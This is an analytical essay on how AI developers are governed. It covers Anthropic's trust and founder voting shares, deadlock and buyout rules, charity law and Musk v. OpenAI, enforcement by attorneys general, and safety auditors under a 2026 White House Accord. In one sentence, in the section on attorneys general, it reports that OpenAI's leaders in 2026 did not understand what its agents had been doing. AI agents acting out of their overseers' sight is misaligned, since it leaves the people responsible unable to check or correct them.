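In the earlier example, an engineer with enough shares would prefer an early release even if she thought the model was dangerous. The same incentive is far stronger for Anthropic's founders. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, which were worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million excluding the 80% of their shares that they have pledged to give away, but it would cost a trustee nothing.

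Having no financial stake is a considerable advantage for the trustees. They can assess the same evidence as the founders without a fortune biasing their judgement, and investors cannot win them over by making the shares more valuable. The public also has more reason to believe them if they say a release is safe.

The trustees' financial independence may not extend to the board, which makes the decisions. Anthropic noted in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares to align their interests with those of shareholders. If Anthropic pays the directors elected by the trust this way, they will have a financial stake that the trustees lack. The trustees could avoid this by electing only directors who agree to be paid in cash, though that might shrink the pool of candidates.

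Trustees may also have financial interests through the organisations they work for. Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs all work at nonprofits. Bilanz reports that Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund that could give money to nonprofits. A trustee whose employer hoped for a grant would have reason to stay on good terms with the company and to want a high share price. This conflict is possible but has not been reported, and Anthropic could remove it by barring grants to trustees' employers.

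Loyalty is harder to deal with. The company selected the first trustees, those trustees selected the next ones after consulting the company, and people tend to choose successors who think as they do. This process can favour trustees who already trust the founders even if no one involved is corrupt. A seat on the trust also brings prestige and access to some of the most important people in technology, and trustees who cause trouble may lose both when their one-year term ends. Bernanke, who has a Nobel Prize, presumably needs the prestige less than most people would. A famous trustee also has more to lose from being remembered for approving whatever the company wanted.

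Trustees with other jobs also have limited time. Shah runs a global health organisation and Fontaine runs a think tank, and they must supervise a company whose models change every few months. They can request information, but they have to know what to ask for. Staff who worked only for the trust could help, and the trustees' right to the company's resources might cover the cost.

Investors have the opposite complaint, that trustees who lose nothing when the share price falls may be careless with other people's money. Anthropic warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Yearly terms and the threat of a lawsuit give trustees some reason to be careful. So far, investors have had less reason to worry than the public, because the trustees have mostly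 been slow to use their powers.

The trustees are reluctant to replace directors partly because doing so in the middle of a dispute would frighten customers, staff and investors. They also know what happened to the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman.

The trustees might use a smaller power more often. Suppose they could order a one-month delay that would set the mission back 2 points but be worth 50 if the model proved dangerous. They should then order it whenever the chance of danger is above 4%, compared with 15% or 30% for replacing directors. The founders would also have less reason to call a vote to overrule the trustees, because the month might be nearly over by the time they had organised one.

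## Founder votes, deadlock and buyouts

Anthropic's founders can overrule the trustees only if enough founders agree. Since the public offering in November 2026, seven co-founders have voted together through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Founder LLC, whose only members are the seven co-founders, holds the share. They direct its vote by majority, so any four can decide it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

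Palantir, a data-analysis company, has a similar arrangement for three founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. In Anthropic's version, issuing new shares as the company grows cannot dilute the 50.1%. Each founder's ordinary voting shares (Class A) make up between 1% and 2% of the company. Four founders who together hold roughly 5% or 6% of the shares can therefore outvote everyone else.

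### Two votes on a board seat

The general shareholder vote fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Dario and Daniela Amodei were to take two of them, and Anthropic had not named the third director when Reuters described the plan in September. Suppose the founders disagree about that third seat. Some want a cautious candidate who favours slower releases, and the others want a commercial candidate who favours faster ones. Suppose also that holders of 80% of the Class A shares prefer the commercial candidate.

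If four founders back the cautious candidate and three back the commercial one, all of Class F's votes go to the cautious candidate. If the founders split 3–3 and the seventh abstains, neither side has a majority. Lichtenberg explains that Class F then votes in the same proportions as Class A.

| Founders' vote | Class F (50.1%) | Class A (49.9%) | Result | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
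| 4 cautious, 3 commercial | All cautious | 10.0% cautious, 39.9% commercial | Cautious candidate wins, 60.1% to 39.9% | Four founders |
| 3 cautious, 3 commercial, 1 abstains | 10.0% cautious, 40.1% commercial | 10.0% cautious, 39.9% commercial | Commercial candidate wins, 80% to 20% | Class A shareholders |

In the first vote, the cautious candidate would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A share was voted against them. In the second vote, the founders have no special power, and their Class A shares count like everyone else's.

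Abstaining can therefore change the result. The three founders who lose the first vote need only persuade one of the other four to abstain, not to switch sides, and the decision then passes to investors. A founder with mild doubts might be much more willing to abstain than to vote against old friends, and might welcome being able to say that the shareholders decided. Outside investors, who normally cannot affect the result, would also have a reason to lobby the most hesitant founder.

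The fallback prevents a true deadlock by always producing a decision. It encourages founders to compromise when Class A shareholders would choose something both factions dislike. But if the shareholders agree with one faction, that faction does better by holding out. When safety conflicts with profit, shareholders will probably favour the commercial side more often, so the cautious founders have more to lose from a split. Popular AI reports that the filing "generally" provides for this fallback, which suggests there are exceptions.

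### How founder control ends

Reuters reports that a founder loses their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If the other founders decide what counts as cause, four of them could expel a critic. Donating shares is less risky for a founder's position than selling them. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could donate 98% of their shares and keep their say.

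The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, each departure gives the remaining founders more power. A group of six members can tie 3–3 even if everyone votes. If only three members remain, any two of them can direct a majority of Anthropic's general votes.

Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the founders may also name successors in a ranked list. Because the list is confidential, shareholders may not know in advance who will inherit the votes. Successors count towards the minimum of three, so the share could outlast all the original founders. Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he has no vote in Founder LLC. An eighth member would have made 4–4 ties possible, though nothing suggests that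 Anthropic left him out for that reason.

After Class F ends, shareholders will gain influence gradually. KSL reports that the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. The trust will still fill most of them if its own special share survives.

### The employees' share

Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares. These have no claim on profits and carry votes only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters". Class E shares would not affect either vote in the example above, but employees could vote any Class A shares they own.

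It probably matters most when the founders want to change or overrule the trust, which Mowshowitz says they can do together with the employees. Suppose the founders vote 4–3 to weaken the trust. The four can commit all of Class F, but the change fails if enough employees refuse. The three defeated founders would then have good reason to take their case to the employees.

This gives Anthropic's employees a formal right that OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023, when they could only threaten to leave. The safeguard is imperfect because the founders hire the staff and can dismiss most of them, and employees with valuable shares may dislike a trust that could slow the company down. In a vote on the trust, employees would also have to choose between their leaders and five outsiders few of them have met. A secret ballot would make it easier for them to vote against their leaders.

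### Companies where one founder decides

No such split can occur at Meta or at SpaceX, xAI's parent, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold most of the votes at their respective companies. Each can win a shareholder vote even if all his colleagues disagree with him. Musk now has, in effect, the control at SpaceX that Brockman and Sutskever refused him in 2017.

This makes decisions fast, and some turn out very well. In 2012 Zuckerberg negotiated Facebook's $1 billion purchase of Instagram largely by himself and told the board when the deal was nearly done, the *Wall Street Journal* reported at the time. Few acquisitions have been more successful. The same freedom let him spend heavily on virtual reality, where Meta has lost more than $70 billion since 2021. For years Meta also resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to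 $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to Reuters.

Investors without a majority of votes still have some influence. After Meta's share price fell by about a quarter in one day in October 2022, Zuckerberg cut thousands of jobs and promised a "year of efficiency". But a falling share price only pushes a founder to earn more money. It doesn't help people who think a model is unsafe, and it may hurt them if safety work looks like a cost.

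Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on its board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give some directors more votes than others. On a board of five, for example, the other four directors might have one vote each and Murati five, so she would win 5–4 even if all of them opposed her.

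Such a rule in Altman's favour would have prevented his dismissal from OpenAI. It also removes a board's main power when it no longer believes the chief executive. The directors cannot outvote her, but they can still ask questions, resign or speak publicly. Shareholders might be able to replace a director, depending on how the shares are divided.

Several of Murati's co-founders left within a year. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Luke Metz and Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. They may have left because they had no effective vote. Hirschman's argument makes this plausible, since people have more reason to leave when their objections cannot change a decision.

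There are other good explanations for the departures. Competitors were offering extraordinary pay, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had earlier offered Tulloch a package worth up to $1.5 billion, a description Meta disputed. Press accounts of the January departures also described disagreements about the company's direction, which can arise under any voting rule. OpenAI had no weighted board vote, yet eight of its eleven original founders had left by August 2024. All seven members of Anthropic's founding group have stayed, including for years before Class F existed. Murati's control of the board did not keep her team together, but it is unclear whether it helped drive people away.

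### What research shows about unequal votes

Dual-class companies, which have more than one class of voting share, have become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that they made up 41% of American public offerings in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that, among technology companies that went public from 1980 onwards, those with dual-class shares beat similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed similar stocks by 2.4 points.

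These returns are weak evidence of whether founder control is good governance. Founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on extra votes, so those companies may have done well for other reasons. Buyers also consider governance when deciding what to pay. If they expect a founder to waste $10 of every $100 of value, they will pay $90 and can still earn a normal return. Returns therefore depend on the price buyers paid as well as on how the company is governed.

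Studies of what managers do are more informative. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie measured the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits. Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more, companies more often made acquisitions that shareholders disliked, and investors valued each dollar of a company's cash less. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick similarly found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits and less when insiders had more votes. These findings fit Jensen and Meckling's example of the founder's office, in which a manager who bears little of a cost is more willing to incur it.

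At Anthropic, seven people with about a tenth of the shares hold just over half of the general votes through Class F alone. However, they do not choose most of the board, a power few dual-class founders have given up.

The effects of founder control also seem to change over time. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, 2018) found that dual-class companies tended to be worth more than similar companies when they went public, but that this advantage faded over the following years. In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared 157 dual-class companies. Seven or more years after going public, companies whose founders' extra votes never expired were worth significantly less, relative to their assets and prospects, than those whose founders' extra votes had an expiry date. The companies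 chose their own rules, so other differences between them may explain part of this result.

Lawyers disagree about when a founder's extra votes should expire. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) for a fixed period that independent shareholders could vote to extend. They reasoned that a founder's skills may become outdated, but the founder will still want to keep control. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon replied in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that any fixed date is arbitrary, and that a founder about to lose control may act badly to keep it. They preferred expiry after an event such as the founder's death or departure.

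Anthropic chose a rule that ends founders' control after an event, which suits a company whose founders want to plan over decades. The main advantage of such a rule is that control ends when the founders go, so the option to name successors weakens it considerably. A vote every ten years on whether to keep Class F, open only to shareholders outside the founding group, would give outsiders some protection, but it would also give investors a regular chance to remove founders who had put safety ahead of profit.

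All these studies measure value to shareholders, so an AI company that delayed a dangerous model could look worse governed than one that rushed it out. The findings are still relevant to a company's mission, because a founder whom nobody can outvote may neglect the mission as easily as the share price, but the studies don't measure how often founders do so.

### When a court breaks the deadlock

Founders who split votes equally without agreeing how to break a deadlock may end up in court. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded TransPerfect, a translation company, in 1992 and later ran it as joint chief executives. Elting owned half the shares, Shawe 49% and his mother 1%. The founders were also the only directors, so neither side could outvote the other among shareholders or on the board.

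By 2014 Shawe and Elting were fighting over pay, hiring, acquisitions and how much profit to distribute, and each blocked things the other wanted. Shawe secretly obtained thousands of Elting's emails, including messages to her lawyers. Even so, the company kept growing and made healthy profits.

Section 226 of the Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian, an outsider with powers the court specifies, in two kinds of deadlock. In the first, shareholders are too divided to elect new directors. In the second, a divided board cannot act, the shareholders cannot end the division, and the business is suffering or faces irreparable harm. In August 2015 Chancellor Andre Bouchard found both kinds at TransPerfect. Although the company was profitable, the feud threatened its relations with employees and clients and stopped it from making important decisions.

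He considered leaving the founders to fight on, but that would have let the harm continue. He also considered appointing a custodian as a third director to break ties, but that could have involved the court in running a business for years. He ordered a sale instead. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017 by four votes to one. The dissenting judge, Karen Valihura, did not think the law allowed the court to make unwilling shareholders sell a solvent company.

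Shawe won the auction that followed and bought Elting's half for $385 million. The business stayed intact, and Elting received a market price that she might never have obtained by negotiation. But the sale closed almost three years after the order, and the legal costs were very high.

A similar sale would be more worrying for an AI developer. A custodian looks mainly for a high price, and probably only a few very large technology companies could pay it. A court could therefore sell an independent laboratory to the kind of owner its founders wanted to avoid. The custodian of a public benefit corporation might also have to consider its public benefit, but nobody knows how much that would change an auction. The risk of such a sale is a strong reason to agree a tie-breaking rule early. Anthropic's fallback makes a deadlock among shareholders unlikely, and before the offering the chief executive's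 casting vote did the same for its board.

### The Texas shootout

Two owners can also agree in advance how to separate. Under a common clause called a Texas shootout, either owner can name a price for half of the company, and the other must then buy the first owner's half or sell their own at that price. Naming an unfair price is risky because the owner who names it doesn't choose whether to buy or sell.

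Elif and Farid each own half of a small AI company. Elif thinks it would be worth $100 million if she ran it alone, and Farid thinks it would be worth $80 million if he did. Elif names a price of $50 million for a half, and Farid can either buy her half or sell his at that price. By his estimate, buying would leave him with $30 million of value ($80 million − $50 million), while selling would give him $50 million, so he sells. By her estimate, Elif is left with $50 million of value ($100 million − $50 million).

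She might do better with a lower price. At $42 million Farid would still sell, because buying would leave him with only $38 million. But at $38 million he would buy, because that would leave him with $42 million, and Elif would get only $38 million for half of a company she values at $100 million. If she can't tell how much he thinks the company is worth, $50 million is the safe choice, because it leaves her with $50 million whether he buys or sells.

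The clause works less well if one owner knows more than the other. Suppose Elif runs the research and has just seen a promising result that Farid has not. The price she names may reveal it. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Richard Brooks, Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier, 2010) found, in a model and in experiments, that owners with private information tended to avoid shootout offers. They preferred ordinary offers to buy or to sell, which the other side could refuse, so the owners sometimes failed to separate.

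Unequal wealth is a bigger problem. If Farid can raise only $20 million, Elif can name a price of $21 million. Buying at that price would leave him $59 million better off than owning nothing, but he cannot pay it. He has to sell his half, which he values at $40 million, for $21 million. Elif gets the company because she has more cash, even if Farid would be much better at running it.

Time and credit can reduce this advantage. Farid values the company at $80 million. If he has six months and a bank will lend him half of that, he can raise $60 million. Setting a price of $21 million would then be a serious mistake for Elif, because he would buy her out at that price. The owners could also set a minimum price through an independent valuation or let Farid bring in a partner.

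None of this helps much with the largest AI companies. Half of Anthropic would have cost about $700 billion at its offering price, which no founder could pay. If OpenAI's founders had agreed a shootout clause in 2017, Musk could have named almost any price, because none of the others had remotely comparable wealth. The clause would have been intended to end a dispute fairly, but it would have given Musk the company when the founders were disputing his control of it.

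### Why a mission has no buyout price

In February 2025 Musk led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion to buy control of OpenAI from its charity. The directors unanimously rejected the offer, and Bret Taylor said OpenAI was not for sale.

A shootout relies on owners who can decide what their half is worth and keep the money if they sell, and a charity has no such owners. Its directors hold its property for a purpose and may not accept a payment for themselves, so a price that would satisfy Farid gives them nothing. They may sell an asset if the sale serves that purpose, but the proceeds must serve it too. For example, a food charity that sells a warehouse can use the money to buy another one.

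A charity that sells control of a leading AI developer cannot easily replace what it gave up. It could spend $97.4 billion on safety research or medicine, which might do enormous good, but it could no longer stop that developer from releasing a dangerous model. Whether the sale would serve the mission depends on how much good the money would do and how well the charity would have used its control. A charity that never used its control might reasonably sell it for enough money. Its directors would need to make that judgement themselves, and a clause that forced them to buy or sell at a rival's price would prevent them from doing so. Most of the charity's wealth would be in the company's own shares, so, like Farid, it would usually be unable to raise the cash to buy.

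The trust that elects Anthropic's board majority holds a share with no claim on profits, so a buyer would get only power over the company. The filing says that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if someone not bound by the mission obtained the share, KSL reports. Directors would therefore keep their duty to balance interests, but the new owner could choose ones who gave profit much more weight.

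Founders can avoid expensive buyouts by separating a person's financial stake from their vote. A member of Founder LLC who quits Anthropic loses their say over Class F but can keep their ordinary shares, so the others don't need to raise billions to end a dispute. OpenAI's founders could have done the same in 2017 by tying votes to working at the company and transferring a departing founder's vote to an independent director.

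A dispute over releasing a particular model also needs a default outcome, because a court could take years to decide. Whether a tied vote delays the release or lets it go ahead, people who prefer that outcome have a reason to keep the vote tied. A charter could halt the release for 60 days after a tie and then give the decision to a technically qualified outsider whom both sides had chosen before they knew what the dispute would be about.

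## Courts, attorneys general and auditors as outside enforcers

An outsider can break a tie between insiders who ask for help. If the insiders all prefer to neglect the mission, none of them will ask, and most outsiders have no legal way to step in. A court hears a claim only from someone with standing (the legal right to bring it), and fear of a dangerous model does not give anyone standing.

### Who may sue

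| Who sues | What they can enforce | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State attorney general | A charity's purpose and the proper use of its assets | Must choose to act |
| Director of a charity | The same | Usually has to oppose colleagues |
| Donor to a charity | The purpose of the donor's own gift | The gift needs a specific purpose, and not every state allows the claim |
| Shareholder of a Delaware PBC | The directors' duty to balance profit, the mission and the people affected | 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of shares if that is less |
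| Shareholder of a California benefit corporation | The duties that come with its public benefit | No minimum holding |
| Member of the public | None of these | |

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the OpenAI Foundation, Delaware's because the charity is incorporated there and California's because the charity operates and holds its assets there. They have no such role at Anthropic, which no charity controls.

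Section 367 of the Delaware Code sets the thresholds of stock that PBC shareholders must hold to sue, and lets them combine their holdings to reach them. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% of the shares was worth about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other large investors could have sued. For Anthropic, 2% was worth about $28 billion at the offering price. Because its shares are now listed, $2 million worth is enough (about 24,100 shares at $83), so a thousand people with $2,000 each could qualify together.

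Shareholders who sue over how directors balanced competing interests would probably lose. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, a Delaware court accepts their decision unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must also generally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so a critic usually cannot buy shares afterwards to challenge it.

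California's benefit corporations, its version of the PBC, are easier to challenge. Any shareholder may sue, and so may anyone who owns at least 5% of a parent company. The company's bylaws can also give others the right to sue, such as an independent safety group. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so these rules do not apply to them.

California courts gradually let donors enforce charitable trusts. Until 1964 only the attorney general could do so, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit. That year the state's supreme court allowed others with a "special interest", such as trustees, to sue, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over a university's failure to appoint a qualified person to a professorship in heart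 and chest surgery. Donors elsewhere may still be unable to sue, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* describes a model law that would let them.

### The claims in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued as a donor who had given OpenAI's charity about $38 million. He could not sue as a shareholder because he owned no part of OpenAI's company, which he had asked Altman to make clear in public in 2019.

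Musk therefore had to show that his gifts created a charitable trust, which requires a specific charitable purpose. A gift to a hospital creates such a trust if it is for medical research, but not if it is for the hospital's general use. Musk said he gave his money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who heard the case, refused in March 2025 to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She indicated that she would be inclined to stop the company from escaping the charity's control if there was a trust, according to Fortune (2025).

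OpenAI then argued that Musk had no standing because his money had passed through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds. Donors to such funds give up ownership of the money, take an immediate tax deduction and later advise the fund where to send it. The judge rejected this argument in January 2026, reasoning that accepting it would leave a great many charitable gifts with no one to enforce their terms. She also held that California's rules on standing applied to OpenAI, although it is incorporated in Delaware, because its main activities and charitable assets were in California.

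Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. The judge set the antitrust claims aside for a possible second phase, and Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. Fortune (2026) reports that this left two claims: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The second alleged that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit obtained at Musk's expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI to breach the trust.

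In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk sought as much as $134 billion, all of it for charity. Goldman (2026) gives the figure as $150 billion in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk also wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI (2026) reminded the judge that Musk had once complained that its plans lacked the attorneys general's approval. By then both attorneys general had accepted the restructuring on the terms of October 2025, so a victory for Musk would have let one donor overturn their agreement.

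### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered the alleged wrong or had reason to. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates for discovery were 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim. The same dates appear in devtake, which adds a third, 14 November 2021, presumably for the claim against Microsoft.

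OpenAI had good evidence that Musk knew earlier. Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, 11 months before the first cut-off date, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk replied that he learned the true extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. His claim had some basis. Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", but the company could pay them more than $250 billion before the charity received the rest. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk this figure, or told him that the charity had transferred almost all its intellectual property to the company.

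The two sides disagreed about the facts, so the judge held a trial with an advisory jury, whose opinion she could reject. The jury heard three weeks of evidence and took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman quotes her as saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

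The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder's (2026) report on the verdict form. Neither they nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke its terms or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. Musk's charge that they stole a charity therefore remains unproven, and the verdict does not establish that OpenAI kept its promises. The court also did not rule on whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful.

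The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, much longer than Musk had. The January ruling that donors have standing came from a trial judge, so other judges need not follow it.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Law professor Shubha Ghosh says in *He Took Too Long* (Syracuse University College of Law) that such findings can rarely be appealed, because the rule is usually clear. An appeal must also usually wait until the trial court has dealt with every claim. In July Musk won an order that could lead the judge to consider his antitrust claims (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). No appeals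 court was known to have ruled by early December.

### David Schizer on the charity's bargains

The jury also heard evidence about whether OpenAI's charity had behaved properly, but the finding on timing meant jurors never had to use it. Much of that evidence came from David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers hired. He had never been an expert witness before, and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000, or 200 to 250 hours of work at his hourly rate.

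Schizer focused on two deals, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 recapitalisation. According to the Mendocino Voice, he thought the charity gave up significant value in both without adequately assessing what it received in return. Like his other opinions, this one depended on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson challenged Schizer's expertise, arguing that he knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer answered that he did not need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board must do. Jackson's main point was that the charity's stake was now worth about $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money prevented OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer said a board that had done its job could have had more.

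Schizer had the stronger argument in that exchange, because a large payment can still be too small. If a charity gives up something worth $300 billion and receives $200 billion, it has lost $100 billion, even if it struggles to spend what it has. But he could not show that the charity was underpaid without valuing what it gave up. His criticism of the process is easier to test, since a court or an attorney general could ask for the directors' valuations and the minutes of their discussion. Neither man's figures include the value of the charity's control over how OpenAI builds AI, which matters more to the charity's mission than another $100 billion.

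### When the enforcer is a competitor

Musk had a real grievance as a donor, but he also founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and xAI is a plaintiff on some of the claims the judge deferred.

Throughout the case, OpenAI used Musk's interest in a rival AI company, xAI, against him. Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI for xAI's benefit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI also countersued Musk over what it called a "years-long harassment campaign" that included "a sham bid" of $97.4 billion for its assets. Arab News' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* reports that the judge let those claims proceed. At the trial, Musk conceded that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

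Few people without a competing interest could afford such a case. Suppose a lawsuit costs $50 million and has a 10% chance of success, and any damages go to the charity. An ordinary donor who sued would spend $50 million and get nothing back. A competitor whose business would be worth $2 billion more if the court broke up the defendant could expect to gain $200 million before legal costs. Sending the damages to the charity is sensible, but it leaves competitors among the few people with a financial reason to sue.

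Musk's claims could be true even if his motives were bad, and his lawsuit benefited the public. Brockman's journal and much of the sworn testimony about OpenAI's board became public because Musk, a very rich competitor, kept the case going for years. Neither the attorneys general's review nor WilmerHale's investigation gave the public anything comparable.

The danger is greater when the plaintiff chooses what to ask for. A competitor may seek the remedy that does most damage to the company, even if it also hurts the charity, which owns more than a fifth of the shares. It may also drop a good case in exchange for something it wants, such as a licence. California reduces these risks by letting the attorney general authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue on the public's behalf under the state's supervision. Musk did not get that support; Reuters reported in 2025 that California's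 attorney general had declined to join his case and doubted that it served the public interest.

### What attorneys general can see

Attorneys general can demand documents from charities, question people under oath, and ask a court to remove directors or recover misused assets. In California, a charity must also notify the attorney general before it disposes of substantially all its assets. These powers gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware leverage over OpenAI in 2025, since it could hardly complete its recapitalisation while they objected.

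These powers work best on things that leave a record. State lawyers can read a contract with a company in which a director has invested, count the directors who sit on both boards, or check whether directors received their annual training. They would have much more trouble noticing that the Foundation's directors had never asked the company for computing power because they knew the request would be unwelcome. They also cannot easily judge whether a model is safe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own leaders did not understand what its agents had been doing, so an official who relied on the company's reports could not have known either.

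California's attorney general also supervises more than 100,000 other charities. The office could hire technical experts for an investigation, but it would first need a reason to open one, and that would probably have to come from an employee or a journalist.

SB 53, the California law that protects some whistleblowers, also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This power does not depend on charity law, so it covers Anthropic too. The fine would be very small for a company that raised $122 billion in one round, though the company might care about the publicity.

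Attorneys general often settle, and in OpenAI's case they had good reasons to. They would have had to prove their claims against a very well-funded opponent. An order that stopped OpenAI from raising money might have destroyed much of the value of the charity's stake, which they had a duty to protect. A judge might also have been unwilling to order terms as detailed as the powers of a safety committee, but OpenAI could agree to such terms in a settlement. The attorneys general also faced some political pressure. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, although the company said it had no such plans.

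The officials lost much of their leverage when they settled. Before October 2025, OpenAI needed them not to object, but now they must start a case to change anything. They would also have to admit that a deal they had praised was not working. They could have kept more influence by making their consent temporary, for example by requiring OpenAI to show every three years that the Foundation's control was effective. Investors would have disliked the uncertainty, and OpenAI might have refused.

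### Auditors under the White House Accord

An auditor working inside a company can see things that an attorney general cannot. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight.

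The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

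Each company will therefore normally choose and pay its own auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

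AI companies could copy part of this by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and a board like that could assign them if the companies did not control it. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations are competent to audit an advanced AI model, and some of them already work for the companies. Checking the auditors' work would also be harder, because a second team can repeat a chimney measurement, but two teams may reasonably disagree about whether an AI safeguard is adequate.

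If the companies keep choosing their own safety auditors, it matters who within each company makes the choice. American law requires the audit committee of a listed company's board, not its managers, to appoint the financial auditor. For safety audits, OpenAI could give this task to Kolter's committee, and Anthropic could give it to the board committee whose members the trust elected. Directors at Meta and SpaceX would be less independent, because Zuckerberg and Musk can replace most of them.

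The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. The companies will write those standards themselves, so a company could pass its audit by setting standards it already meets.

The Accord's pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms partly as "police yourselves". The administration has considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

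Other laws may make the promises partly enforceable in the meantime. A listed company that falsely tells investors it follows its safety auditor's advice could face a lawsuit for misleading them. But investors can sue only if they lose money, and they may never learn what the auditor found. A listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change and disclose certain disagreements. No similar rule covers safety auditors, so a company could quietly replace one who was too strict.

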